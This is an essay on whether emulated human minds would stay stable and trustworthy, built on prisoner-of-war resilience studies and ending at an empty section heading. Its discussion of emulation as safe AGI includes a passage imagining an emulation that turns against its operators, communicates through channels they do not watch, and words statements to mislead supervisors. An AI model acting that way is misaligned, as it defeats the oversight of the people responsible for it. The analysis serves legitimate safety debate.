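# Human resilience under hardship and the stability of sentient brain emulations

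## What a brain emulation is and why its stability is in doubt

A brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think, feel and act as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The idea is that if a brain works by physical processes in its cells, a computer that carries out the same processes should have the same memories, habits and temperament. The person who supplies the brain is the original, and each running instance of the model is a copy. Because an emulation is software, an operator could start many copies from a single scan. Philosophers dispute whether such a model would be conscious. If it is conscious, it can suffer, and suffering may make it work less well or turn against the people who run it.

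Some people expect that. Others reply that people have stayed level-headed and kept their promises through war, prison and years of punishing work, and that carefully chosen volunteers might do as well inside a computer. The strength of this reply depends on how people have coped with hardship in the past, and on how closely life as an emulation would resemble any of their lives.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

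*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for stability because a person's calm in a crisis is evidence about a copy only if whatever kept the person calm also operates in the copy.

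To build an emulation, a team would have to record how living neurons respond to their inputs, map how they connect, and run a model that fits both. Present mapping methods destroy the brain, so the original must already be dead. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a complete wiring diagram called a connectome. Programmers turn the diagram into equations, adjust them until the model reproduces the recorded activity, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensory input and carries out its movements.

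Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for brain emulations that a fixed wiring diagram does not meet. The model's connections must grow and disappear as they do in life, and it must include neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Mood and recovery from a shock depend heavily on both, and most current models largely omit them.

By late 2026, researchers had full connectomes of the nematode worm *C. elegans* and of the fruit fly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* presented a map of the complete brain and central nervous system of an adult male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. Mapping of mammal brains is far less complete. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues cited was a cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain, in which people had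 fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Teams have run simulations near human scale on large computers, but with simplified neurons and as tests of feasibility. Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, guessed in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a first human emulation might come by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, with an error of 20 to 50 years. He expected AI to speed up some steps enormously, but tissue handling would still be limited by the time the chemistry takes.

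The most widely watched demonstration came in March 2026, when the chief executive of Eon Systems, a start-up, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons that exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems acknowledged that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that the virtual body could already walk and groom, and that the brain model only selected from a few behaviours. A simple script that made the fly groom when it met dust and eat when it met sugar would have produced much the same video. Soon afterwards, other researchers got a network based on a worm's wiring to drive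 a fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy, and the same caution would apply to a human emulation that seemed calm.

Other projects use similar terms for models that are not emulations. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of scans of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, and a model that learns to match them is a simulation in the sense above. Nobody can yet test how an emulation responds to strain, so the argument about stability has to start from what is known about humans.

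### The hope for a safer kind of AI

Interest in emulation as a safety measure goes back at least to 2009. In an informal poll at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced technology, most workshop participants thought emulation would make for a safer arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with the full range of human mental abilities. Anna Salamon presented the case at an AGI conference in 2011, in joint work with Carl Shulman. Both worked at the time for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later released the recording (MIRI 2014).

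Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that a powerful mind rearranges the world to suit its goals, and that most goals pursued on that scale would kill us. A designer who starts from scratch must find one of the very few goals that would be safe. An emulation begins with the values of an actual person, which makes it "a relatively known quantity". We know roughly what people are like, so we could prepare rules and institutions before running the first emulation. We could also test one emulated person repeatedly from the same starting point, then place that person in a role with tight checks.

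Running emulations faster would help too. Salamon imagined a country that reaches emulation four years ahead of its rivals and runs its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than real time. During those four years, the researchers would experience four thousand years of subjective time, which they could spend on safety. In the abstract of a related talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon added that existing knowledge of psychology could guide the choice of whom to emulate.

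She saw emulation as a step towards building something else more carefully, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation arrive first, and so far it is behind. AI systems built from scratch now do skilled work in many fields, while nobody has emulated a mouse. An emulation might still be worth having whenever it comes, because its values would be known.

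But people's knowledge of human minds comes from minds in bodies, living among other people at ordinary speed. If an emulation became deeply distressed, its builders would again be dealing with a mind they couldn't predict, and one with human cunning. Running it fast makes the problem worse. By Salamon's own arithmetic, at a thousand times normal speed, a supervisor who checks once a week sees the emulation once in nineteen of its years. If it turned bitter in the second year, it would have about seventeen more to act on that before anyone noticed. Repeated testing helps only for the period tested, so a copy's good behavior over a subjective month doesn't show how it would behave in its tenth year.

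### Two arguments that emulations would break down

The economist Eli Dourado states the fear bluntly in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*. Dourado is a former student of Robin Hanson, who regards emulation as the most likely route to AI. Dourado starts from the idea that human beings are Stone Age apes who sit at desks and eat grain. Culture has changed much faster than physiology, and he takes the amount of mental illness in rich countries as a sign of the mismatch. Moving from an office to existence without a body would be a far larger change than the already large one from hunting and gathering to an office.

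Dourado grants that builders could send an emulation the signals that a brain gets from sunlight, exercise and a suitable diet. But he argues that for every factor they controlled there would be "perhaps thousands we have never considered", so emulations would almost certainly go insane. He accepts that the copying itself may succeed, but expects the builders to see a human mind break down instead of getting cheap labour. He doubts that later attempts would go much better, if anyone allowed them.

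Being "poorly suited" to an environment does not by itself make a mind "almost certainly insane." Dourado says that fifteen percent of people in developed countries are severely depressed, which looks high given that 5.6 percent of American adults had a serious mental illness of any kind in 2020. But even if he is right, the other 85 percent live in surroundings that fit their brains badly and are not severely depressed. An emulation also need not be bodiless, since the engineers who work on the problem consider a virtual body part of what they have to build. Dourado's point about unknown factors is stronger. Builders can supply only what they know a brain needs, and they would discover most omissions because the emulation suffered from them.

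In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), a philosopher and a psychiatrist, use a stricter argument to reach a milder conclusion, that an emulation has the same propensity for mental disorder as its original. They reason that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder, and that a whole brain emulation by definition reproduces the functions of the brain it copies. As evidence of the brain's propensity, they cite the American figure just given and another that puts mental illness of any severity at 21 percent of adults in the same year. They are considering copies of healthy brains, since a copy of an ill brain would obviously be ill, and they leave aside the separate danger of faults that builders might introduce by mistake.

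The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest. A propensity for mental disorder leads to illness in some people under some conditions. An emulation that inherits it is as likely to fall ill as its original would be in the same circumstances, which gives no reason to expect emulations to fall ill more often than people do. The premise about copying also applies to every mental function, including the ability to calm down after a fright or to find a reason to carry on. If a faithful emulation inherits its original's capacity for disorder, it also inherits the original's resilience, which is the capacity to stay in stable mental health under hardship or to return to it soon. Krzanowski and Krzanowski do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their premises.

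The two arguments make a better case together than either does alone. A faithful copy would have a human breaking point, and its builders would put it in an environment where no human has ever lived. Whether it broke would depend on the person they copied and on what they did to the copy.

### The resilience argument

The hopeful reply can be laid out in five steps.

1. Many people stay sane, capable and committed through severe hardship, or recover soon after it.
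2. Psychologists can pick out unusually hardy people in advance.
3. People hold up better when they believe in the purpose of a task and have freely agreed to it.
4. A faithful emulation keeps the traits that made its original hardy.
5. Life as an emulation is no worse than the hardships that people have already borne, in any way that matters to a mind.

If all five steps hold, emulations of well-chosen volunteers would probably be stable enough to trust. This argument is reconstructed from separate sources. Salamon proposed something close to the second step, and the fourth is Krzanowski and Krzanowski's premise about copying, used here to support the stability of emulations.

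The first three steps can each be true to a greater or lesser degree, and weak versions may be enough. An army needs most of its soldiers to cope, but an emulation project can run many copies of the same person, so it needs only a few originals who can cope, perhaps one. If one volunteer in twenty could bear life as an emulation and psychologists could find that volunteer, the failure of the other nineteen would not matter.

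That makes it very important to select the right people to scan. People hold out partly because of temperament and partly because of luck, such as a lenient guard or a friend in the next cell, and that luck does not carry over in a scan. A psychologist who studies survivors afterwards can easily confuse the two. To test step 2, we need to know whether anyone can predict who will cope, and how often those predictions are right.

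The last two steps connect the human evidence to emulations, and more cases of human heroism can't replace them. Step 4 requires the copy to stay faithful for as long as it runs. An emulation could match its original for an afternoon but drift away over a year because the model handles learning or stress slightly wrongly. Step 5, which Dourado denies, has to cover exposure, meaning both how severe a hardship is and how long it lasts. Good conduct during a terrible two weeks is therefore weak evidence of good conduct over a tolerable decade. Step 5 must also cover things that have never happened to anyone, such as waking as one of many copies or losing a month of memories in a reset, which returns an emulation to an earlier saved state.

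### Distress, competence and loyalty

Step 1 relies on the vague phrase "holding up", which can refer to distress, competence or loyalty. Distress is suffering that the mind feels, whether or not it affects the mind's work. Competence is the continued ability to do skilled work reliably. Loyalty is continued commitment to a person, group or cause under pressure to abandon it. A person can hold up in one of these respects but not in another. For example, a surgeon in deep grief may operate perfectly well, an exhausted soldier may be devoted to the unit but too slow to help it, and a prisoner who is clear-headed, well fed and in fair health may decide that the other side is right.

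The psychiatric definition that Krzanowski and Krzanowski use shows how easily the three can be confused. It counts a pattern as a disorder if the pattern either causes significant distress or impairs functioning. By that standard, an emulation that suffers constantly but never makes a mistake is disordered, and so is a cheerful one that can no longer do its job. Their conclusion that emulations inherit a propensity for disorder therefore leaves open whether builders should expect distress or impaired functioning.

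The safety case depends mainly on trustworthiness, which means being competent and keeping commitments that others can rely on when they cannot check every act. Records of distress are only indirect evidence of this. Misery may impair judgement or cause resentment, but many miserable people do their duty, and a contented traitor shows no distress. Loyalty doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because people can be loyal to a bad master. Salamon acknowledged this when she put a picture of marching soldiers beside her remark that emulations would share our values.

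Distress also matters in itself. If emulations are sentient, a reliable but miserable workforce would satisfy the safety case and still be a moral disaster. Evidence that people can work through agony would then be worrying, because it means that a worker who performs well may still be suffering.

### Who is missing from the records

Evidence about hardship comes mostly from people who survived it and later answered questions. Survivorship bias is the error of treating them as typical of everyone who faced it. Suppose 40 of the 100 prisoners in a camp die. Years later, 45 of the 60 survivors answer a questionnaire, and 36 of those 45 are in good mental health. A report could truthfully state that 80 percent of respondents were well, but those 36 people are 60 percent of the survivors and 36 percent of the prisoners. Even if the 15 survivors who didn't reply were all well, the figure for the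 whole camp would be 51 percent.

How much this misleads depends on why people dropped out. If some prisoners died because they had given up, the sample is missing the worst mental breakdowns. If they died of dysentery or were shot, their deaths reveal little about their minds, and some may have been as mentally stable as any survivor. An emulation cannot die in these ways, so such deaths should not count as evidence against its stability. Old records seldom let us separate the two groups, because despair and disease often contributed to the same death.

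Memoirs also overrepresent people who behaved well, since they have more reason to write one. Psychiatrists mostly see the veterans who ask for help and rarely meet those who returned to ordinary life, so clinical records overrepresent people who struggled. The most useful studies start with a list of everyone who was exposed to the hardship, and account for those who died or didn't reply as well as those who did.

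## American prisoners of war in Korea and North Vietnam

Prisoners of war are a better test of resilience than most groups of survivors because armies keep lists of the soldiers they lose. Historians therefore know how many prisoners died in captivity, and doctors know which survivors to look for afterwards. Their captors also attacked their loyalty directly, which is not part of ordinary hardship. Many Americans came to hold oversimplified views of these prisoners, thinking of the men captured in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 as collaborators and the men North Vietnam held in the 1960s and early 1970s as heroes.

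### Indoctrination in the Korean camps

North Korean and Chinese forces captured 7,190 American servicemen, and 2,730 of them, or 38 percent, died in captivity. *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), an Air Force officer's thesis at the Naval War College, compares this with a death rate of 11 percent among American prisoners in the Second World War. Wolters found no record of a successful escape. Americans later argued about the conduct of the men who survived these conditions.

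After China entered the Korean War, its officials put prisoners through a political programme, which the officials called thought reform and Americans called brainwashing. Schein's *Brainwashing* traces the English word to the Chinese phrase *hsi nao*. The officials saw themselves as healers. Their theory, as Wolters explains it, was that everyone raised in a non-communist country carries ideological poisons that the right treatment can remove.

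The captors obtained collaboration in small steps, without having to ask prisoners to change sides. A captor would ask a prisoner to make the easy admission that America had faults, then to write a list of them and sign it. Next the prisoner might read the list to a discussion group or over the radio. In a conclusion quoted by Global Dashboard, Edgar Schein, an MIT psychologist who studied the Army's prisoners, found that few men avoided collaboration altogether and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use.

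Captors used force on some prisoners instead. A history on the U.S. Marine Corps website quotes Captain Dee Ezell, whose captors kept him in solitary confinement. For five months they made him sit on the floor all day with his legs pulled up under his chin. They questioned him daily and finally declared him a war criminal.

Civilians held in China came under similar pressure. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners whom the Chinese authorities had arrested in 1951 and held for one to five years. All 25 had made incriminating confessions, the fastest within two days. One of them, an Italian priest, had promised himself beforehand that he would say nothing false, and he lasted two weeks. Lifton met only people whom China expelled after they had been through the programme, so his sample would leave out anyone who refused to the end and died in prison. This weakens Wolters's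 claim that the confessions are evidence that character is no protection. The confessions also don't show that the prisoners changed their beliefs. The interviews do suggest that interrogators with enough time can get the statements they want from most people, including people who prepared to refuse.

### How many prisoners collaborated

The fullest count, reported by Wolters, comes from a team under Julius Segal that studied the personal histories and camp conduct of all 3,323 Army soldiers who came back. The team classed 15 percent as participators, who had been recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge, and 5 percent as resisters, who had either been recommended for a decoration or carried out at least two distinct acts of resistance. It had little information or conflicting accounts about the other 80 percent.

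Segal's team then compared 238 participators, 138 resisters and 203 of the men in between. Participators and resisters did not differ significantly in age, education, rank, religion, civilian occupation or length of service, but they did differ in how they responded to rewards. Promises of better food, clothing or money influenced 92 percent of the participators and had no effect on 90 percent of the resisters. Violence played a smaller part than most people had assumed. More than three quarters of the participators had met with little or no abuse or threat of it, and only 3 percent had suffered severe mistreatment, while guards beat the men who refused.

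The finding about rewards is partly circular, because a researcher who knows that a man cooperated and ate better will tend to conclude that the food influenced him. The lack of differences in background is harder to dismiss. It matters for the second step of the resilience argument, the claim that psychologists can identify hardy people in advance, because the Army could not have predicted from ordinary personnel files which soldiers would refuse a bribe.

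Other counts vary widely, depending on how collaboration was defined. *Barbed Wire Command*, a legal study of command in prison camps, cites a Defense Department committee that found 192 of 4,428 returning prisoners, or one in 23, chargeable with serious misconduct. The committee pointed out that the FBI had records of alleged misconduct for one American in fifteen. Wolters also gives much higher figures, with nearly a third of the prisoners counted as informers or propagandists and more than 70 percent as having cooperated to some degree.

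Twenty-three American prisoners at first refused to go home, as the think tank FPRI (2016) recounts in a review of McKnight's history of the group. Two changed their minds, and military courts convicted both. The other 21 received dishonourable discharges, which, according to Foreword Reviews' *We Fight for Peace*, later shielded them from prosecution.

The defections caused horror in Washington, but fewer than one in 200 of the surviving prisoners defected. By contrast, only 31 percent of the Chinese prisoners held by the United Nations forces chose to return to China, according to Asian Review of Books' *The Interrogation Rooms of the Korean War*, which reviews a study by Monica Kim. Those prisoners did not choose freely either. Men in the camps maimed or killed others whom they suspected of backsliding, so a prisoner's declared allegiance could depend on the men he was held with.

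### Weak characters or ordinary prisoners

The journalist Eugene Kinkead argued in *The New Yorker* that the prisoners had given in through their own weakness, and blamed American institutions for producing such men. Charles Mayo, a doctor who testified before a United Nations committee in 1953, thought it more surprising that so many had held out. He described two men who had not yielded. The captors had sentenced one to death twelve times. The other had dug his own grave and heard a firing squad's pistols click on empty chambers.

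The sociologist Albert Biderman defended the prisoners in *March to Calumny*. As Time's *Collaboration in Korea* summarises the book, military officials who wanted tougher discipline had spread the claim that one prisoner in three collaborated. Most of what they counted as collaboration was harmless or unavoidable. For example, prisoners could write home only on paper printed with doves of peace. Biderman thought that only twelve of some 4,000 prisoners had succumbed to brainwashing, and that most had come home more anti-communist than before. Some wrote joke confessions when their captors demanded them, including one soldier who promised "never again to call Wong that no-good dirty son-of-a-bitch."

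Biderman also claimed that the worst collaboration often came from the men who had resisted most and had been punished for it more than they could bear. This is hard to reconcile with Segal's figures, in which very few participators had suffered severe mistreatment. Both could be right if the resisters who broke were a small group who did unusual damage, but the sources don't include a count of them.

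Biderman has the better case about what the men believed. Twelve converts, or even 21, is a tiny number after years of hunger and lectures. But someone deciding whether to trust an emulation would also have to ask about behavior, as Kinkead did. An emulation that passed secrets to a stranger in exchange for small comforts would be untrustworthy even if it still believed in its employer's cause.

### The Code of Conduct

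In August 1955 President Eisenhower issued a Code of Conduct for American servicemen. According to the official booklet *US fighting code* (1959), the code grew out of studies of behaviour in Korea. Wolters reprints the code's six articles. A captured serviceman must keep resisting, try to escape, and accept no special favours from the enemy. He must keep faith with his fellow prisoners, and the senior man must take command. Under the fifth article he must give his name, rank, service number and date of birth, evade further questions "to the utmost of my ability", and make no disloyal statement.

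Two of these rules address weaknesses that the Korean camps had exposed. The ban on favours removes the first small step towards collaboration, and the rule about command gives a prisoner someone other than the guards to obey. Training in the Code also made servicemen think about capture before it happened. Biderman's *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity*, which draws mainly on survivors of captivity in Korea and China, reports that very few former prisoners recalled seriously considering the possibility beforehand.

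Wolters nevertheless judged the fifth article unrealistic, because cruel treatment had forced some people of every culture and character type to collaborate. People cannot live up to a rule that holds them fully responsible for what they say after they have passed their limit. When Wolters wrote this, in 1971, several hundred Americans were still in North Vietnamese prisons.

### Aviators in North Vietnam

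Fewer Americans were captured in Vietnam than in Korea, and a larger share of them survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Honor Bound* counts 771 captured, of whom 113 died in captivity and 658 came back. Unlike the prisoners in Korea, most of those held by North Vietnam were aircrew who had been shot down, so they were largely experienced officers who had been through flight training. Of the prisoners released together in 1973, 88 percent were officers. *A Summary of the 42-year Follow-up of Vietnam Prisoners of War* (Albano, Raza and colleagues) gives their average age at capture as just under 30 and their average captivity as four and a half years.

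The North Vietnamese tortured the aviators regularly and often held them in solitary confinement. Prisoners released in 1973 had spent an average of about 30 weeks in solitary, and the longest recorded spell was 390 weeks, or seven and a half years. Treatment and food improved before their release.

The prisoners responded by organising themselves. Navy Medicine, the Navy's medical service, calls the tap code the cornerstone of their communication. The code arranges the alphabet, without the letter K, in a grid of five rows and five columns. For each letter, a prisoner tapped the row number and then the column number on the wall to the man on the other side. Men who never saw one another could pass on names and orders this way, and senior officers could command as the Code of Conduct required. One prisoner, put in front of a Japanese television crew, signalled in Morse code during the interview.

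Some prisoners cooperated, and many more had private doubts. *GI, Veteran and POW Voices of Conscience* cites an estimate that 30 to 50 percent were disillusioned or cynical about the war by 1971, which is surprising for career pilots. Many expressed dissenting views over Radio Hanoi or to visiting journalists and peace activists, though later accounts of the war mostly left them out. It is hard to know how freely they spoke on their captors' radio station. Disillusionment was also not necessarily disloyalty, since a man could decide that the war was a mistake and still refuse to inform on other prisoners. If the estimate is even roughly right, the resistance in Hanoi did not depend on everyone believing in the war.

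### Forty-two years of medical examinations

When the prisoners came home in 1973, doctors and mental health specialists spent several weeks examining them, using a 477-page form. The armed services offered yearly check-ups for the next five years. The Army and Air Force then stopped, but the Navy continued, and its programme became the Robert E. Mitchell Center for Prisoner of War Studies in Pensacola, Florida. The Navy also recruited a comparison group of 138 combat-experienced naval aviators, each matched to one of its 138 captured aviators. Former Air Force prisoners joined the Navy's programme in 1993, and former Army prisoners joined in 1997.

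Albano and colleagues analysed 8,579 examinations up to the end of 2015. They had medical data on 485 of the 662 returned prisoners, or 73 percent, and on 123 of the comparison group. At some time in those 42 years, 29.0 percent of the Navy and Marine prisoners, 31.9 percent of the Air Force prisoners and 67.7 percent of the Army prisoners were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting disorder of intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alarm. The odds of a diagnosis were 9.6 times higher for the Navy prisoners than for their comparison group, which implies a rate of about 4 percent among aviators who flew in combat but escaped capture.

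At the end of 2015, 97 of the 138 captured naval aviators were still alive, the same number as in the matched comparison group of 138 men. The comparison group was more prone to alcohol dependence than the aviators.

These PTSD rates are well above the 4 percent long-term rate that appears in popular accounts. The U.S. Naval Institute's *What Can The Vietnam POWs Teach Today's Combat Veterans?* gives that figure for the former prisoners, compared with more than 30 percent for Vietnam veterans in general, and credits it to a study by the Mitchell Center and Pennsylvania State University. Part of the gap may come from what each study counted, since the higher rates include men who had PTSD and recovered. The higher rates are therefore the better measure of whether captivity ever made these men ill. *Does Wartime Captivity Affect Late-life Mental Health?*, a study of 292 of the men nearly 30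 years after their release, found generally low levels of PTSD symptoms, although a substantial minority had clinically significant anxiety or depression.

The Center's figures have weaknesses, because attendance was voluntary and many of the diagnoses came from outside doctors who may have applied the criteria loosely. The Navy men averaged 22 examinations each and the Army men five, so doctors had more chances to find something wrong with the Navy men. That makes the Army's high rate more striking, unless the Army men who came forward after 1997 were mainly those who already had symptoms. A similar effect may have occurred among the officers. In a 2001 survey of 498 former prisoners, reported in *Long-Term Health Consequences and Sources of Health Care for RPOWs* (Stoloff, 2001), 82 percent of the air officers whom the Center had examined rated their health as good or better, compared with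 86 percent of those it had not examined. Among the men who had not been aircrew, mostly Army enlisted men, the figure was 61 percent.

### What predicted a good outcome

*Optimism Predicts Resilience in Repatriated Prisoners of War* (Segovia, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used the Center's records to study which men stayed mentally well. It counted a man as resilient only if he had never received a psychiatric diagnosis in 37 years. Of 440 living former prisoners, 252 met this standard. The other 188 had been diagnosed, most often with PTSD alone.

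Segovia and colleagues narrowed 109 possible predictors to six. Men who stayed well tended to be officers, to have been older at capture, to have spent less time in solitary confinement, and to have had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress on their return. They also scored lower on a scale of antisocial traits and higher on optimism, defined as a habit of explaining bad events as temporary, limited and caused by something outside oneself. When the researchers put all six predictors into one model, only age and optimism remained reliable.

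The optimism finding is hard to interpret because psychologists measured optimism about two years after the men came home, when those who had come through well would have had good reason to be cheerful. To address this, Segovia and colleagues checked whether early signs of mental illness explained the result, and found that they did not. But without scores from before capture, they could not tell whether optimism had protected the men or had lasted because they were doing well.

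James Stockdale, the most senior naval officer in the Hanoi prisons, said that the prisoners who did not make it out were the optimists, who said they would be home by Christmas. *Psychosocial facets of resilience* uses the remark to argue that optimism alone is not enough. The remark does not contradict Segovia and colleagues, because they measured how people explain misfortune, while Stockdale was talking about men who fixed their hopes on a date. He was also talking about men who had died and so could not answer a questionnaire in 1975.

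Segovia and colleagues' model correctly identified 87 percent of the resilient men and classified 70 percent of all the men correctly. Guessing that everyone would stay well would have been right 58 percent of the time. The analysis included 131 resilient and 93 non-resilient men, so the model must have marked about 164 men as likely to stay well, and about 50 of those later became ill. The model was also tested on the same men whose data were used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. A project that needed only one volunteer could choose from the very top of the scale and would probably do better, but it still could not be confident about any one person.

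### Prisoners of Japan and of the 1973 war

Other groups of prisoners fared much worse. Engdahl and colleagues (1997), in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in a Community Group of Former Prisoners of War*, interviewed 262 American veterans of German, Japanese and North Korean camps who were living in Minnesota and nearby states. Few had ever sought psychiatric help, so the sample avoids the usual bias towards patients. Of the 56 who had been prisoners of Japan, 84 percent had suffered from PTSD at some time and 59 percent still did more than 45 years later.

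A survey published by the National Academies found a much lower lifetime rate among prisoners of Japan, 33.3 percent, but it was based on 54 interviews, and many of those invited never took part. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures. Both studies covered only survivors, and 38 percent of the 33,000 Americans held by Japan died as prisoners, according to Navy Medicine Operational Training Command's *Robert E. Mitchell Center Remembers the Past to Prepare for Future* (2022).

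Engdahl and colleagues describe one of these men in detail. Japanese troops forced him onto the Bataan Death March in the Philippines in 1942. His weight fell from 155 pounds to 80, and he swam to shore from two prison ships after American planes hit them. He went home, married, raised three children and worked as a postal clerk for 36 years. At 74 he still had daily intrusive memories and frequent nightmares. His employer would have had no reason to doubt his competence, but a doctor who asked the right questions would have found that he had been ill for half a century. Excluding one man with no impairment, the men in the study with current PTSD scored on average in the range for mild symptoms on a measure of everyday functioning. The researchers add that many had learned in the camps to suppress their feelings. An emulation might likewise do its job for decades while in distress the whole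 time.

Israeli research gives another reason for caution because it suggests that harm can appear very late. In the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Egypt and Syria captured 240 Israeli ground soldiers. Egypt held its prisoners for about six weeks and Syria for about eight months. Researchers interviewed the former prisoners in 1991, 2003 and 2008, together with veterans of the same fronts who had avoided capture. The comparison was unusually good because, according to *Traumatization, Loneliness, and Suicidal Ideation among Former Prisoners of War*, the researchers matched the two groups on tests of likely military performance that the army had given them when they were drafted. *Echoes from the past* accounts for the men who dropped out of the study at each stage, including those who had died.

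Thirty years after the war, about 23 percent of the former prisoners had PTSD, compared with about 4 percent of the other veterans. The former prisoners' symptoms had worsened between 1991 and 2003, and tended to begin later than those of the other veterans. *From the Frontline to the Homefront* (Solomon, 2020), a review of two decades of this work, describes both delayed-onset PTSD and PTSD that returns after fading. Some men who seemed well eighteen years after their release were ill by the thirtieth year. Tests that ran an emulation for a few subjective years would miss a problem that appeared this late.

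The table lists the main rates. The studies counted cases differently, so only rates within the same row can be compared closely.

| Former prisoners | How the researchers counted PTSD | Former prisoners with PTSD | Comparison group with PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Navy and Marines (Albano and colleagues) | Any diagnosis in 42 years | 29.0% | about 4% |
| Vietnam, Air Force (Albano and colleagues) | Any diagnosis in 42 years | 31.9% | about 4% (naval aviators) |
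| Vietnam, Army (Albano and colleagues) | Any diagnosis in 42 years | 67.7% | about 4% (naval aviators) |
| Korea (National Academies) | Interview, at any time in life | 41.3% | 32.7% |
| Held by Japan (National Academies) | Interview, at any time in life | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Held by Japan (Engdahl and colleagues) | Interview, at any time in life | 84% | none |
| Israel, 1973 war (*Traumatization, Loneliness, and Suicidal Ideation*) | 30 years after the war | about 23% | about 4% |

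### Selection, training, treatment and homecoming

Flight schools reject unstable candidates, but this selection did not fully protect the Vietnam aviators from the effects of captivity. The PTSD rate was about 4 percent in the comparison group, who had passed the same selection and flown in the same war, and captivity raised it to 29 percent. Selection may have kept the rate from rising higher, but showing that would require data on unselected men who went through the same captivity.

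The Army prisoners come closest, and their rate was more than twice as high. But they differed from the aviators in several ways that could matter. They were about five years younger at capture, only a third of them were officers, and many were captured in South Vietnam, where Stoloff says prisoners were treated more harshly. Their captivity was shorter, averaging under three years, so its length cannot explain the gap. The effect of rank cannot be separated from the effects of the other differences. Officer status dropped out of Segovia and colleagues' combined model, but that model included only about 20 enlisted men, too few to show whether rank mattered.

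Age at capture has the most consistent support as a predictor. Older men did better both in the study by Engdahl and colleagues and in the work on Vietnam prisoners. This is useful for choosing whom to scan, because age is easy to check. But age did not distinguish Segal's resisters from his participators in Korea, so whatever protects older men from lasting distress does not seem to help them resist bribes.

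The effect of training is nearly impossible to isolate. The aviators knew the Code of Conduct, and the prisoners in Korea had nothing like it. But the aviators were also mostly officers, and a different government held them. Studies of political activists tortured in Turkey test the value of preparation more directly.

How badly the prisoners were treated clearly affected their later mental health. Engdahl and colleagues found that the severity of the men's suffering was the strongest predictor of PTSD, even half a century later, and torture predicted PTSD symptoms among the Vietnam prisoners nearly 30 years after release. Segovia and colleagues emphasized the men's character more than the severity of their ordeal. But they measured severity mainly by time in solitary confinement, and nearly all the men they studied had been through something terrible. Among people who have all suffered badly,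 differences in character will seem to explain more than they would in a group whose experiences varied more.

Many former prisoners credit their homecoming for their recovery. In *50 years later, Operation Homecoming a 'symbol of the last warriors'* (Greene, 2023), Tom McNish, a retired colonel, said that PTSD was hardly noticeable among them because of the nourishing welcome they received. A good welcome probably helped, since Engdahl and colleagues found less PTSD among men with more social support after the war. But many of the Army prisoners came home in the same operation, and it did not protect them from PTSD. Homecoming may matter more for emulations than it did for the prisoners, because these men recovered, to the extent they did, after they were released, and an emulation whose hardship was its ordinary working life would have no such release.

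### Whose side the prisoners were on

Supporters of the resilience argument can fairly cite the Hanoi prisoners as evidence that people keep their commitments under torture. The prisoners' commitments were to their country and to each other. They cooperated as little as they dared with the people who controlled their food, their company and their chances of survival, so the most resilient prisoners were the least trustworthy from a camp commander's point of view.

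An emulation's operators would have more control over it than any camp commander had over a prisoner. They could decide what it sees, whom it talks to and whether it runs at all. One important difference is that a volunteer, unlike a prisoner of war, would start out on their side. But if an emulation came to see its operators as captors, the qualities they chose it for would work against them. It would not give in to threats or offers of comfort. It might look for ways to communicate that nobody had thought to watch, as prisoners did when they could only tap on a wall. It might also word required statements so that they meant the opposite, as the soldier did when he promised to stop insulting Wong. A supervisor who did not share its sense of humour could easily miss this.

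Choosing someone more pliable would not be safer either. Segal's participators responded to rewards, so an emulation like them would be easy for its operators to manage, but just as easy for a thief or rival who got hold of a copy. The operators would need someone who refuses bribes from everyone else and continues to see the operators as the right people to work for. Prisoner-of-war studies can help with the first requirement, though they show how poorly anyone can test for it. They provide little evidence about the second, since the men in them were never asked to be loyal to people who had locked them up. Other people have been asked for such loyalty, including prisoners who did skilled work for the governments that had imprisoned them.

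## Soldiers in long combat and doctors on long shifts

Unlike most prisoners of war, soldiers at the front and doctors on night shifts have to keep doing skilled work while frightened or exhausted. Armies and hospitals often know how long they have been working, so researchers can study how many days of combat or hours awake people can stand before their work suffers, and how far rest helps. The operator of an emulation would want to know the same things, because software can run day and night and the operator would be strongly tempted to let it.

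### Screening recruits

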